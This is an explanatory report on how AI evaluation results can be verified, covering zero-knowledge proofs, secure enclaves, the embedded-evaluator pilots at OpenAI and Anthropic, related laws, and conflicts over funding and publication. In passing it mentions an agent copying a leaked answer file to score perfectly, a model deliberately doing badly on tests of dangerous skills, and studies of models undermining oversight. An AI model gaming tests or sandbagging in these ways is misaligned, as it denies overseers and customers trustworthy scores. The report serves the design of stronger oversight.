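A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In an AI evaluation, the secret is the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes the method below, which uses zkSNARKs, short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check.

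1. The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic operations. From this list, software creates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the normal way.
3. For each answer, the developer makes a proof that a model whose weights have a particular hash produces that answer from that question.
4. The developer publishes the proofs together, or combines them into a single proof of the overall score.
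5. Anyone can use the small key to check them.

If a customer later doubts that an answer came from the tested model, the developer can be challenged to prove that it did. Challenging answers at random keeps the number of proofs small. If a developer secretly used another model for 10% of its answers, 29 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

Making a proof takes far more computation than checking one. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), one proof took 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, to make and 2.69 seconds to check. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, so proofs for a 100-token answer would take more than three days unless the developer made them in parallel. The key for making proofs took up 219 gigabytes.

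Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 times as many parameters as the language model. If proving time rose in proportion, proving one token would take nearly three years. This is a crude estimate, because proving time depends on the number of operations rather than the number of parameters. An image model with four times as many parameters as the language model took only 142 seconds. Newer methods may also be much faster. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes rapid progress up to August 2025. But South and colleagues concluded that their system could not yet handle the most advanced models.

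### What a valid proof leaves open

With either method, a valid result shows that a specific model got a specific score on a specific test. The result also covers the settings if they are part of the hashed program. This rules out some of the simplest frauds, such as inventing a score or testing one model and selling another.

A signed score from the enclave doesn't show that the test was valid. If an agent finds the answer file and copies it, the enclave will still put a genuine signature on the perfect score. In the published design, only the overall score leaves the enclave, so nobody outside would have a transcript that could reveal the copying. An auditor using this method for agents should have the enclave send out encrypted transcripts as well. Schnabl and colleagues tried the method only on simpler tasks, such as answering questions and summarising text.

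A proof also can't rule out earlier runs of the test. Suppose a model's true success rate on a dangerous skill is 20%, and the test has 50 tasks. A developer that ran the test ten times and published only the lowest score could expect to report about 11%, and its proof would still be valid. The drop would be smaller if the model tended to solve the same tasks every time. As with ordinary logs, the developer needs to tell an outsider about every run before it starts.

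Keeping test questions secret makes private rehearsals harder and stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but it doesn't prevent a model from deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills.

Remote attestation requires trust in the hardware maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the audit on several makers' hardware lets each reader choose whom to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions. Zero-knowledge proofs instead require trust in mathematics and correct software, so they would be preferable if they were fast enough.

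### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same, with "employee-like access". An evaluator with that much access could check the answers to nearly all the questions above.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, but acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

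On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to |
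| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI selects the tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's work is the most relevant to test integrity. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from early December its staff will see selected evaluations, many transcripts and the models' raw reasoning. They can also use some of their own tests. This should let them find bad tasks and transcripts that have been misread. But the published terms don't mention who can edit the graders, and because OpenAI selects the evaluations, Transluce may not learn about the ones it left out. Transluce says its access is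 not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI announced that assessors may receive source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, among other things, depending on their task (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The pilots could therefore extend to the test environment. However, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This is a serious gap if staff decide in a chat to drop a run or restart a server. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

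### What the accord and the laws add

The table shows whether each commitment or law covers the test environment as well as the published result.

| Commitment or law | What it provides for | Whether it reaches the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Potentially all of it, depending on terms that were still open in October |
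| OpenAI's pledge | Embedded evaluators, beginning with the four pilots | Partly, where OpenAI has agreed to it |
| White House accord | Six companies will work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices | Only if the company and its auditor include it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Only if auditors examine how the tests ran, and not just whether the developer followed its written policies |
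| California's AB 1405 | Enrolment of AI auditors with the state | No; it concerns the auditors |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint experts, and request access to the model and its source code | Indirectly, since officials can run their own test and demand the developer's documents |

The accord, which the companies signed in September, is voluntary. NPR points out that without uniform rules, evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess.

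The European Commission's powers are the strongest in the table because it can use them without a developer's invitation. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document their adversarial testing. But documents written after a test may not show who could edit the grader during it. The Commission's powers would be more useful if it specified which records developers must keep before the run.

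### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator may be lenient with a company that pays it. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

The joint business is probably a bigger problem than the fee. European banks pay their testers too, but the authority can object to their choice, and the fee covers only that job. A firm that also sells its client's products has much more to lose from a damaging report.

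An evaluator can refuse payment from the developer it evaluates, but doing so is expensive. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and a workspace. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluation needs a viable business model. One solution would be for a regulator to charge every developer a fee and choose the evaluators itself.

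### Secrets that overlap with evidence

Companies have good reason to protect both the attack methods in hacking tests and their training methods, which an evaluator who works at two companies could carry from one to the other. But the details a company wants to hide may be the ones a reader needs to judge the test.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that its existing evaluators controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

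The pilots' terms follow this approach. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An outside regulator would be a better recipient, since the committee belongs to the organisation under review.

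According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but there is much less reason to delay reporting an altered score, because customers may already be relying on it.

### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. Transluce hopes to carry out a longer assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, but the two haven't finalised the details. Transluce's staff may wonder whether a harsh first report would make the longer assessment less likely. Its best protection against this pressure is its promise to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

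Employees can feel the pressure too. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, employees who hear about the case may be less willing to tell an evaluator that somebody changed a grader.

Public bodies can have the same problem. The British government's AISI was unable to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. The European Commission has a legal right to ask for access, but it may need to hire experts from the same few organisations that depend on the developers' goodwill.
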